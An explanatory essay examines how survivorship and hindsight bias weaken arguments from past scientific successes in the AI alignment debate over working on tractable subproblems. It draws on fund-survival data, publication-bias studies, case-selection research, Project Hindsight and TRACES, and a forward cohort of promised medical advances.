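# Survivorship and hindsight bias in historical arguments for working on tractable subproblems

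## The argument from past successes and the two biases

Scientists often approach a hard problem by solving an easier piece of it first, and many well-known successes began that way. People who defend this approach cite those successes as evidence that it works. Survivorship bias and hindsight bias can make that evidence look stronger than it is. Survivorship bias is judging a strategy by the cases that remain visible after the failures have dropped out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was after learning it. Both are relevant to a dispute in AI alignment, a young field, about whether most of its work goes to the right problems.

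Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) cites a common definition that requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to all match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. So in practice, according to the same document, current research covers only behaviour.

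A *tractable subproblem* is a part or a simplified version of a hard problem on which researchers can make visible progress now. The *core problem* is the part that somebody must solve for the whole to count as solved, as people stated it before anyone had solved it. The timing matters because one could otherwise wait to see which part gets solved and then call that part the real problem, which this report calls *relabeling*. In alignment, behaviour is the part that researchers can measure today, and they disagree about whether work on it helps solve the rest.

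### The streetlight critique

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the large majority of AI safety researchers choose problems because the problems are easy, not because they are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. In this *streetlight critique*, he compares them to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

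Wentworth offers two main explanations of how the field got there. The first is selection, in which people with tangible output stay and keep their funding, whatever the output is worth. The second is that researchers flinch away from hard problems. Suppose a researcher wants to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and notices that tampering with the sensors humans rely on could make some problems undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate sensor readings, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. Researchers justify this kind of retreat afterwards, and a common justification is that the easier version will at least make useful marginal progress.

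Wentworth's post assumes that the popular research directions miss the bottlenecks and links to other writing for the case. Selection for visible output would fill a field with easy work whether or not that work led anywhere. Wentworth concedes this in brackets, writing that it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". The critique therefore needs a separate premise, that work on the easy problems won't reach the core, and critics of the post disputed that premise. In a later review, one reader held that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability.

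The worry arises in economics as well as in AI. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how access to data on past attempts can hinder breakthroughs.

### The reply from history

The *argument from past successes* is the reply that hard problems in science were often solved by people who started with tractable subproblems. A contributor to LessWrong, the forum that carried Wentworth's post, wrote in 2025 that a great many useful tools turned out to be "lit up by streetlights". The contributor's example is ChatGPT, which was built up in small steps. ChatGPT was the language model GPT-3 with some further training, GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2, and GPT-2 was a decoder-only transformer, a kind of network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Earlier researchers had added an attention mechanism to recurrent neural networks,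 which read a text one piece at a time, and the transformer kept the attention mechanism but dropped the recurrent part. Enough steps of this size led to Google's Gemini 2.5, a system that, by the contributor's account, seemed absolutely impossible in 2014.

The contributor also concedes that solving the easy pieces often makes no progress on the hard ones, even though the easy pieces take up the vast majority of researchers' time. The contributor accepts that nobody is likely to stumble on an alignment method that works for superintelligence before stumbling on superintelligence itself, and that much of the work will never enter the final chain. But the contributor argues that if the hard parts need insights far beyond anyone's present reach, researchers have no choice but to start at the beginning of the chain and keep checking whether the hard parts have come closer.

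That answer depends only on the claim that nobody can yet find a way to start on the core problem. Wentworth disagrees. In his experience some people can, especially physicists, who tend to see ways to approach a problem where others see none. The history of the research that led to ChatGPT has no bearing on who is right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument earlier, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He observed that basically all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude hacks and intuition, and expected researchers to align deep learning systems in a similar way. He contrasts experiment with theory, which isn't quite the same as contrasting an easy piece of a problem with its core. But he too takes a feature that past successes had in common to be a good strategy.

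### Missing cases and rewritten cases

Anyone who picks an investment fund by comparing the ones on sale today runs into survivorship bias. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, ranked actively managed US stock funds by their performance over five years and then followed them for another five. During the second period, 23% of the worst-performing quarter of funds closed or merged with others, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. More funds disappear over longer periods. Nelesen, Hyman and Flaherty (2026), in *SPIVA® Canada Mid-Year 2026*, report that 43.9% of Canadian equity funds failed to survive ten years. An investor who averages the records of the funds still open leaves out a large group in which poor performers are overrepresented, so the average overstates the industry's performance even if every record is accurate.

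Histories of science can omit *research programs*, which are sustained efforts by several people on one problem with a shared approach. A *stalled program* is one that made progress on its subproblem but did not reach the core problem by a stated date. If people forget stalled programs sooner than successful ones, a list compiled from memory or textbooks will have the same defect as the investor's list.

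Hindsight bias affects how we judge the cases that do make the list. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumor on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a more recent X-ray on which the tumor is unmistakable, testifies that the first physician should have seen it in the earlier one. The second physician is right to use the new X-ray in treating the patient, but wrong to suppose that the first physician had access to what it shows.

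Roese and Vohs distinguish learning from experience from hindsight bias. Knowledge of an outcome is useful for decisions about the present and future, but it misleads when people use it to judge what somebody could have known earlier. An engineer today may fairly learn from the ChatGPT chain that scaling up language models worked. It is much less clear that anyone looking at GPT-2 when it was new could have known it would lead to something bigger. Alignment researchers are in that earlier position, because they have to choose their subproblems before they know which ones will lead to further progress.

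Survivorship bias and hindsight bias are easy to confuse because both make successes look better than they were. Krakovsky (2004), in an article on the organizational researcher Jerker Denrell, distinguishes them. Records of failure tend to disappear because companies with bad strategies go out of business or change course. Denrell says statistical techniques could correct for this if it were the only problem. But even when people know as much about a failure as about a success, they describe essentially the same behavior differently, calling a decision "visionary" if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly.

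A historian can correct one bias and keep the other. One who studies every program in a field, including the failures, avoids survivorship bias but might still describe the winners' early work as groundwork and the losers' as a detour. Correcting this hindsight bias requires documents written before the outcome was known. Another historian might quote only letters and grant proposals from that earlier period, but collect them only from laboratories that went on to succeed. This avoids hindsight bias, but correcting the survivorship bias requires adding laboratories that failed.

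### Can, usually, and more often than direct attack

Suppose every success on a list happened as described. Someone citing the list could still be making any of at least three claims: that starting with a tractable subproblem *can* lead to the core problem, that it *usually* does, or that it does so *more often than direct attack*, meaning work on the core problem from the outset. People who cite such lists seldom say which claim they mean.

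One sound case is enough to prove the "can" claim. In such a case, people had stated the core problem beforehand, a program began with an easier piece of it, and there is some reason to think that work on that piece contributed to the solution. ChatGPT may not qualify, since the LessWrong post names no problem that anybody had set out to solve in 2014, but it would be surprising if the history of science contained no such case. Proving the "can" claim would do little to resolve the disagreement, though, because Wentworth already concedes, in brackets, that the easy things may be the right ones.

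The other two claims are about rates, and a rate needs a denominator. Take an invented list of twenty solved problems. Eighteen fell to programs that began with a tractable subproblem and two fell to direct attack. That looks like a rout. Here are four histories, also invented, that would each produce the identical list:

| History | Programs that began with a tractable subproblem | Programs that attacked directly | Does starting small usually work? | Does it work more often than direct attack? |
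|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 30 succeed (60%) | 2 of 40 succeed (5%) | Yes | Yes |
| B | 18 of 180 succeed (10%) | 2 of 200 succeed (1%) | No | Yes |
| C | 18 of 24 succeed (75%) | 2 of 2 succeed (100%) | Yes | No |
| D | 18 of 900 succeed (2%) | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | No | No |

The list of successes fits every combination of answers, so we can't use it to decide among them. A longer list wouldn't help, because two hundred successes in the same proportions would fit four larger histories just as well.

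Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. Write T for "began with a tractable subproblem" and S for "succeeded". Then

P(S | T) = P(T | S) × P(S) / P(T).

A good list of successes gives an estimate of P(T | S), the share of successes that started small, which is 90% in the invented example. The "more often" claim is true exactly when this share is larger than P(T), the share of *all* programs that started small, including failures. P(T) is 47% in history B, so the claim is true there, but it is 98% in history D, so the claim is false. The "usually" claim also depends on P(S), the success rate of all programs.

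One can generally learn little from successes alone, but Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) identify a narrow exception in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. They note that one can draw a valid conclusion from a sample of successes if the sample is representative and one already knows the base rate from elsewhere, though they consider both conditions rather unlikely in practice. Here, the second condition amounts to knowing how common the strategy was among programs that failed, which a list of successes leaves out.

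If Wentworth is right about how common streetlighting is, this problem is worse for his opponents. In a field where nearly everyone begins with easy problems, nearly all the successes will have begun with easy problems too, even if direct attack would have worked better. Aschenbrenner's observation about deep learning, that "basically all progress was empirical", has the same weakness. It is a statement about P(T | S), with "empirical" in place of T, and it would be just as true if basically all the failures had been empirical too. Denrell illustrates this weakness for business students with the example that all successful executives brush their teeth.

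A list can also mislead about the successes themselves. Any success has many features, so a writer who wants to recommend one of them can usually find a few successes that share it. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with a toy population in which 4 of 5 hand-picked successes have a certain feature, but only 6 of all 17 successes do. Across the whole population, the feature is associated more with failure than with success. Similarly, famous scientific successes that began with a tractable subproblem may also have had other things in common, such as money, talent, or a new instrument that arrived at the right moment, and any of these could explain why they succeeded.

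Success stories can sway people even when they know the examples were picked to make a point. Lifchits and colleagues tested this with five billion-dollar companies, including Spotify, that each had one founder who had graduated from college and another who had dropped out. One group saw the companies with the names of the graduates, and a second group saw them with the names of the dropouts. Participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded such a company, and a winning bet paid a dollar. The analysis kept only the 1,317 people who had correctly answered questions about how one-sided the examples were. Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts. Among people who saw no examples, the figure was 47%.

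The participants were online workers with a dollar at stake and little other information, and the researchers acknowledge that the forced choice between two options may have inflated the gap. An alignment researcher who reads a list of scientific triumphs can probably think of some failures unprompted. Still, the participants saw only five names in a table and a warning, while a list of famous discoveries generally comes with a story and no warning.

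Most lists of successes come from *backward tracing*, which starts from a known success and looks for the research that led to it, so it cannot find programs that led nowhere. Supplying the denominators requires a *forward cohort*, a set of projects that an investigator fixes at an early date and follows to see how each one turned out. The investigator needs a *sampling frame*, a list from which to draw the projects, such as a funder's records or a catalog of open problems. The investigator must also choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases whose success rate will be applied to a new case like alignment. Some programs will still be running when the study ends. Statisticians call these cases *censored* because their outcome is unknown, and it would be wrong either to count them all as failures or to leave them out.

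The historian does not have to recover every failure. Lifchits and colleagues point out that where successes are rare, researchers can collect many of them, add a small random sample of the failures, and correct for the unequal sampling. But they can draw a random sample of failures only if somebody kept a record of them.

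## How stalled programs drop out of the record

A research program has to pass five filters before anyone can cite it in an argument about research strategy. Researchers have to stay on the problem, funders have to keep paying them, they have to publish, textbook authors have to include the work, and the person making the argument has to remember it. Failures usually pass each filter less often than successes, and these differences multiply. If a success is twice as likely as a failure to pass each filter, it is 32 times as likely to pass all five.

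### Who stays and who gets paid

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrates the earliest filter with two invented researchers just out of university. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is not making progress toward a solution, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and a sense of progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck.

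This kind of selection also distorts the history of the field. Alice's direct attack failed, and she may never write about it. She worked alone for only a few months, which doesn't amount to a research program, so even a historian who tried to count every program would find Bob's and miss her attempt. Direct attacks then look rarer and less prone to failure than they were.

Alice and Bob are only a thought experiment, and one commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* called its verdicts on the two problems massively overconfident. The commenter suspects that people often declare an approach hopeless after stopping at the first apparent hurdle. If so, Alice's departure would be weak evidence about whether her problem was solvable. But at least one real person resembles her. Another commenter described working on the hard version of the problem alone and without funding, for months at a time,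 and burning out on every attempt. That comment may be the only public record of the work.

Funders can affect the record by rejecting new proposals or by refusing to renew grants. Rejecting a proposal mostly changes which strategies people try, because nobody knows yet how the project would have gone. By the time a grant comes up for renewal, funders have seen some results, so they can selectively end the projects that are failing.

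A rejection doesn't always end a project, either. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass review. Applicants said they had gone ahead with 324 of 437 declined projects, or 74%. Those with more time for research were more likely to go ahead, while their budgets mattered little, probably because cheap survey samples were available. A theorist attacking a hard problem doesn't need much equipment but may need years, which few people can afford without a salary. As another of Wentworth's commenters pointed out, funders struggle to know whom to support if good work stays illegible for years. Rejection by funders therefore probably ends a larger share of direct attacks on hard problems than of survey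 experiments.

### What researchers write up

TESS keeps a list of every study it has run, so researchers can count those that were never published. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 studies from 2002 to 2012. It classified a result as strong if the tests supported all or most of a study's hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses failed, and mixed otherwise.

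| What happened to the study | Null (48 studies) | Mixed (82) | Strong (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers never wrote it up | 31 (65%) | 10 (12%) | 4 (4%) |
| They wrote it up but it did not appear in a journal | 7 (15%) | 32 (39%) | 31 (34%) |
| It appeared in a journal | 10 (21%) | 40 (49%) | 56 (62%) |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null results to be published in a journal. Most of the gap arose because researchers were less likely to write up null results. Among the studies they did write up, 59% of the null results and 64% of the strong ones were published, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

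Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen said they saw no prospect of publication, and nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. In those two cases, the published record contains the positive results but not the null results from the better studies.

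TESS studies are expensive and have already passed competitive review, so their authors have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. The filter against null results seems to be much stronger elsewhere. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Of the nearly 40,000 that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and about 2% reported only null results. They estimate that a significant result is 10 to 100 times as likely to be published as a null one.

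That range comes from a model whose main version assumes that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, but that a typical test detects a real effect only a quarter of the time. About 80% of tests should therefore come out null. The estimate also counts a null result as missing if it appears in the paper but not in the abstract. Other reasonable assumptions still gave strong selection against null results.

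The problem may be shrinking in some areas. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* covers TESS projects that began after those in the earlier study, and finds that researchers still leave insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less often. In *The state of null results*, a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, 98% recognized the value of sharing negative results.

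Unlike a null result, a stalled program may produce decades of published papers on its subproblem. Those papers survive, but they tend not to state plainly that the core problem is still unsolved, since no single paper needs to. A failed direct attack is much more like a null result, because it may leave nothing to publish.

Alignment researchers can post their work online without going through a journal, but that doesn't remove the problem, because researchers in the TESS studies did most of the filtering themselves. One of Wentworth's commenters, who had seen unreported null results waste a great deal of effort in cognitive neuroscience, suspected that alignment researchers also report a lack of progress less often than progress. The commenter asked anyone who had worked hard at something and got nowhere to post about it.

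### What textbooks keep and debaters recall

Textbook authors have a good reason to leave out failures. A student of aerodynamics needs to understand lift and has little use for a list of machines that never flew. But the omission becomes a problem when someone uses the textbook as a history of research strategy. The essay *Timing Technology* includes the claim that all major success stories overshadow a long list of predecessors who did the same thing and were unlucky. "All" is probably too strong, but where the claim holds, the strategy can't explain the success, because the forgotten predecessors used it too.

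Debaters then choose their examples from the cases that are still in the textbooks. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* quoted a 2017 post by the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun, who was answering a talk that had compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer, all of which worked. He left out alchemy, even though he was responding to a comparison with it. Alchemists experimented for centuries without a sound theory of matter and never made gold.

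Scholars of economic development had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which were all growing fast. All five governments tightly controlled labor, and many scholars concluded that repressing labor helped growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) tested this conclusion by adding developing countries that these studies had left out. She scored each country from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the much larger sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries, if anything, grew slightly more slowly.

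Specialists in East Asia chose their countries by region rather than by growth, but this did little to reduce the selection bias, because growth in that region was unusually high. Someone who takes all their cases from deep learning, or from the best decades of physics, has the same problem even if they include every program in the field.

Geddes also reexamined a theory of revolution by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had studied France, Russia and China and argued that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises. Geddes picked nine Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol considered necessary, and found eight defeats in war that led to invasion or lost territory. The pattern had held in all three of Skocpol's cases, but only one of these eight defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without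 any such defeat. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because the countries weren't a random sample and the measure of threat was crude.

Where a history ends can also mislead. The economist Albert Hirschman's study of Chilean inflation covered the years up to 1961, when the rate had fallen to 10% from 84% in 1955. He suggested that competing groups eventually learn that inflation is futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. A history of a research program can mislead in the same way if it ends in the program's best year.

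She still thought that cases chosen for their outcome were ideal for tracing how something happened and suggesting hypotheses. A good history of one solved problem can show in detail how a subproblem led to the core problem. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to compare rules for choosing cases to test a hypothesis, and found that some led to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others.

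### How much forgetting it takes

Suppose a strategy's true success rate is p. Let s be the chance that people remember a success after all the filters, and f the chance that they remember a failure. Remembered successes then make up a share p·s of all programs, and remembered failures a share (1 − p)·f, so

apparent success rate = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The apparent odds of success are the true odds multiplied by s/f, so the bias depends only on that ratio.

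In a hypothetical set of 200 programs, 160 start with a tractable subproblem and 40 attack the core problem directly. Each kind succeeds 10% of the time, and people remember 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. The last column of the table is based on one different assumption, which the next part discusses.

| | Subproblem first | Direct attack | Direct attack, if failures leave less trace |
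|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Successes | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Failures | 144 | 36 | 36 |
| Chance that people remember a failure | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Remembered successes | 14.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Remembered failures | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Apparent success rate | 67% | 67% | 91% |

If forgetting affects both strategies equally, each appears to succeed 67% of the time when it really succeeds 10% of the time. Remembered successes that started with subproblems outnumber the others four to one, but only because four times as many programs started that way. Someone who could name about 18 successes and 9 failures might reasonably feel well informed about both, while being unaware of another 171 failures.

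The forgetting in this example isn't extreme. Successes are 18 times as likely to survive as failures, but five filters that each favor successes by about 1.8 to one would produce that ratio. In the TESS studies, journal publication alone favored strong results by about three to one.

### Which way the bias runs

If people forget the failures of both strategies equally often, both look too good but the comparison between them stays fair. The bias favors one strategy only when its failures are easier to forget than the other's.

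Failed direct attacks may well be easier to forget. They produce fewer papers, and many end before they become programs. If people remember only 1% of these failures, as in the last column, direct attack appears to succeed 91% of the time and subproblems 67%, although the true rates are still equal. A debater who lists only successes would still count four subproblem successes for every direct one, and wrongly conclude that subproblems work better. A more careful debater, who also tries to recall failures, would wrongly conclude that direct attack works better.

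But some failures are famous, and these can bias the record in the opposite direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a pioneer in alignment and promoted agent foundations, a theoretical research agenda aimed at the hard parts of the problem. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people took this to mean that any similar approach was doomed. If people remember a fifth of failed direct attacks, their apparent success rate in the example falls to 33%, half the rate for subproblems. The direction of the bias could depend on who made the attacks, since a failed institute may be easier to remember than a failed individual.

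People also remember failures in their own field better than failures elsewhere. Another commenter asked readers to think of the top alignment researchers of 2018 and all the agendas that haven't seen much progress. Alignment researchers could probably name several, but might struggle to name as many stalled agendas from 1890s physics. In the example, an insider who remembers half the failures would estimate a success rate of 17%, while an outsider who remembers 5% of them would estimate 67%. An alignment researcher comparing the two fields from memory could conclude that something has gone badly wrong in alignment research, even if both fields succeed equally often.

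A better argument that the historical record understates the value of small steps is that a stalled program may produce a method that somebody else later uses to solve the core problem. The credit usually goes to whoever finished. Chemists took over distillation and much else from the alchemists while dismissing the attempt to make gold. Suppose that 16 of the 144 stalled programs in the example each contributed something essential to a later success. Then 32 of the 160 programs that started with subproblems helped solve a core problem, or 20% instead of 10%. A list of famous successes would leave out these contributions. Failed direct attacks can leave useful pieces too, but others can use them only if somebody wrote them down.

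People who favor direct attack also rely on remembered successes. One commenter pointed out that many great scientists, including Darwin and Einstein, had no publishable results on their main inquiry for years. That is a fair reason not to dismiss someone who has nothing to show yet. But Darwin and Einstein are remembered because they succeeded, and the comparison should include everyone who spent years on a hard question, published nothing about it and never solved it. These people leave little record, so the 1% in the example may be too high for them. Einstein himself spent much of his last three decades looking for a unified field theory without finding one, and people remember the attempt largely because he was already famous.

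Krakovsky describes a similar problem in business. Companies promote managers who do well and push out those who do badly, so an ambitious manager who copies the people at the top may be copying risks that ruined other careers. A young researcher who models a career on Einstein's early years could make the same mistake.

Wentworth's evidence about physicists has this weakness too. He cites the attendees of ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, and says many of them were making progress. People who had tried the core problems and made no progress would have had less reason to attend. One commenter asked whether physics postdocs really make progress on these problems or "just stare at the sheer cliff for longer", and whether anything had come of the conference half a year later. To find out, somebody would have to list the physicists before they started and keep track of the ones who quit.

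## Tracing successes backward and following promising work forward

Governments that fund research want to know which kinds lead to something useful. Since the 1960s, some investigators have tried to find out by tracing successes backward, and others by following cohorts of early research forward.

Most of these studies compared *basic research*, which aims to understand something, with research aimed at a particular use. This differs from comparing tractable subproblems with direct attack, since a researcher can aim at a use and still begin with an easy piece of the problem. But the investigators were also trying to infer a good research strategy from the past, and their disagreements show how much the method of counting matters.

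### Two backward traces with opposite answers

The US Defense Department began Project Hindsight in 1965 to learn what its research had contributed to its weapons. Teams of department staff examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a night-vision scope and a cargo aircraft. They compared each system with the older one it had replaced and picked out the science and technology that only the newer one used. Then they traced each of these advances back to its "events", the points at which somebody had a new idea and tested it. Each team had about three months and considered only work done since 1945.

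*Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events. Of the 686 that the investigators could assign to a budget category, 9% were research and the rest were mostly development work. In 61% of the events, people were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. The teams found very little evidence that recent undirected research, which scientists do out of curiosity, had led directly to better weapons.

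The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, responded by commissioning the TRACES study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its investigators traced five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, a laboratory technique called matrix isolation, and ferrites, the magnetic materials used in early computer memory. They set no limit on how far back they looked, and some of the events they traced dated from the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

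TRACES classed an event as non-mission research if the people involved were seeking knowledge without special regard for its use, and as mission-oriented research if they were seeking information for a specific application. A third category covered development. TRACES classed about 70% of the events as non-mission research.

Each study's findings suited its sponsor. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology during the period, while industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion. Hindsight's investigators credited the department with funding more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the department cited such findings as a reason to keep asking for research money. The NSF would have struggled to justify much of its budget if Hindsight was right, and its staff worked closely with the TRACES investigators. A draft of Hindsight's first report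 had also called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", but the NSF objected to the draft, and the published version left those words out.

Lane (2023) continues the quarrel in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calling Hindsight an objective analysis and accusing the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it. But Hindsight's investigators worked for the department whose research they assessed, and they acknowledged that this might have led them to find more events in its laboratories. They thought another bias offset this one. The team that studied the Minuteman II missile found that companies readily supplied documents showing their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the relevant staff or lacked the records, so credit depended partly on who had kept their files.

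### Why the answers differed

Early critics of Hindsight objected to its 20-year window, and the project's own data partly supported them. Directed basic research had taken about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research had taken 20 years or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that nobody could draw valid conclusions from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research.

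The dates in TRACES allow a rough check on how much the window matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened. About 70 of every 100 events were non-mission, and 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. Between 19 and 30 of the other events did too, depending on how late the development work came. A 20-year window would therefore have cut the non-mission share from 70% to somewhere between 41% and 53%. That is a large drop, but the remaining share is still several times Hindsight's 9%, which also includes directed research, so the window can't be the whole explanation.

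The two studies' findings also differ partly because they counted different things as successes. Hindsight looked for what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked, which excluded anything both relied on, such as Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations. It also included events during the weapon's development, and 60% of the events for Minuteman II came after development had started. TRACES chose innovations that were new in kind and stopped counting when each one was introduced. Improvements to a missile may well draw mainly on recent engineering and the first video recorder on much older science, so both studies could be right about the cases they chose.

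The coding also left room for judgment. Each TRACES team classified its own events, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's. One reader might classify a telephone company chemist's research on crystals as non-mission, while another might classify it as mission-oriented. A simple count of events also gives the invention of the transistor the same weight as an improved fuse. Hindsight's investigators knew this was a problem, and noted that basic science had been comparatively valuable in the few places where they found it.

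Someone who argues from past successes also makes all of these choices, usually without saying so. For example, the history of ChatGPT looks like a series of small engineering steps if it starts in 2014, but different if it starts with the mathematical models of neurons that scientists published in the 1940s.

### What a backward trace cannot find

If a thousand other projects had run during the same years and led nowhere, the percentages in Hindsight and TRACES would have been the same, whether the projects were curiosity-driven physics or missile engineering.

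Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who directed Hindsight, understood this limitation. He states in his report that "only successes were studied", so one can't conclude that the environment it recommends will ensure success. But he then argues that other management styles must have had at least a slightly higher failure rate because they had a lower rate of use. This doesn't follow from a study of successes, because a style that hardly anyone tried would account for few of them however well it worked.

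One of Hindsight's more appealing findings has the same weakness. In at least four cases, scientists pursued an approach that their peers thought had little merit, found new funding elsewhere, and ended up with a dominant technology. The report recommends that every field have several sources of funding, so that dissenters can apply elsewhere. That may well be good policy, but the work of dissenters who turned out to be wrong would not appear in a finished weapon, so the four cases can't show how often funders should back dissenters.

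Hindsight did have one denominator, because the Defense Department knew how much it had spent. Universities, companies and government laboratories each produced a share of the events within a few percentage points of their share of the funding, so none looked more productive than the rest. Spending is a useful denominator because it includes money that went to failed projects, but only if the money was meant to produce the outcome being counted. Per dollar, research funded by the Defense Department was more than three times as likely as other research to end up in the weapons, but most other funders weren't trying to build weapons.

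The investigators left failures out for two reasons. First, a failed weapon needn't mean failed research. The Navaho missile never entered service, yet it supplied a great deal of technology to other systems. Second, they saw no easy way to tell inconclusive research from incomplete research, a problem known as censoring. An investigator can handle both difficulties by stating in advance what will count as a failure and by what date.

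Hindsight's method was fairly repeatable. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and the team with the larger sample found about 90% of the events that the other had found. The two samples also had much the same mix of funders, costs and types of laboratory. This agreement suggests that the counting was reliable, but both teams started from a finished torpedo, so they would miss the same failures.

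### Recounting the ancestry of medical advances

In 1976, the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anesthesiologist Robert Dripps published the best-known backward trace in medicine. They surveyed scientists about the most important advances in heart and lung medicine and identified the key articles behind those advances. They concluded that 41% of these articles reported work that was not clinically oriented when it was done, and that 62% reported basic research. The figures can differ because a basic study may still concern a particular disease.

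*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010) collects the criticisms of this work. By some estimates, around half of the surveys went to basic scientists. The list of advances omitted the discovery of smoking's effects on the heart and lungs, which Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, considered the most important discovery for most doctors treating those organs. The omission also affects the percentages, because the studies that led to the discovery were left out too. Comroe had also argued in print that all major medical discoveries came from basic research involving animals. Greek and Greek also have a stake, since they oppose using sentient animals in such research.

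Jonathan Grant and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a revised method. Greek and Greek report that Grant's team classed between 2% and 21% of the research as basic, and that a related study of the papers cited in clinical guidelines put the figure at 8%. The team concluded that the original method was "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". But their own range is wide, and the 8% may be too low because guidelines tend to cite the trials that settled a question more than the laboratory work that first suggested a treatment.

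Even after the coding is corrected, the share of successes that came from basic research means little without the share of all medical research that was basic. Greek and Greek try to supply that second share with an estimate that about 70% of the research budget of the US National Institutes of Health goes to basic science. This is the right kind of comparison, but it compares a share of dollars with a share of papers. It also ignores the delay between basic research and its effect on patients, which Grant's team put at about 17 years, so the comparison should use the budget from the years when scientists did the research.

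### Following 101 promises forward

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and two colleagues worked in the other direction. They searched about 25,000 articles that had appeared in six leading science journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, between 1979 and 1983. They kept the 101 that clearly promised a major clinical use for their findings in treating or preventing disease, and looked up what had become of each promise by 2003. One of the colleagues, Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, gives the results:

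| Stage reached | Number | Share of the 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper clearly promised a major clinical use | 101 | 100% | |
| Researchers tested the technology in a published randomized trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one such trial was positive | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| The technology was in licensed clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| The technology was in wide clinical use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

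The investigators selected papers by the claims made in them at publication, so later success could not make a paper seem more promising than it had been. They also counted the failures. Someone who traced the one widely used technology backward would find a paper in a top journal that had correctly predicted a clinical use, but would not learn about the other 100 papers.

The table also shows that an encouraging intermediate result can be far from the goal. Nineteen of the 27 technologies that reached a randomized trial had a positive one, but only five were in licensed use. Ioannidis explains why a positive trial can mean less than it seems to. The median trial had only 80 patients. If one treatment works for every ten that don't, and a small trial has a 20% chance of detecting one that works, fewer than 30% of results that meet the usual threshold for significance would be true, even without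 bias. In HIV research, 25 trials reported significant effects on survival before the first really potent drugs arrived, and several of those benefits no longer look credible.

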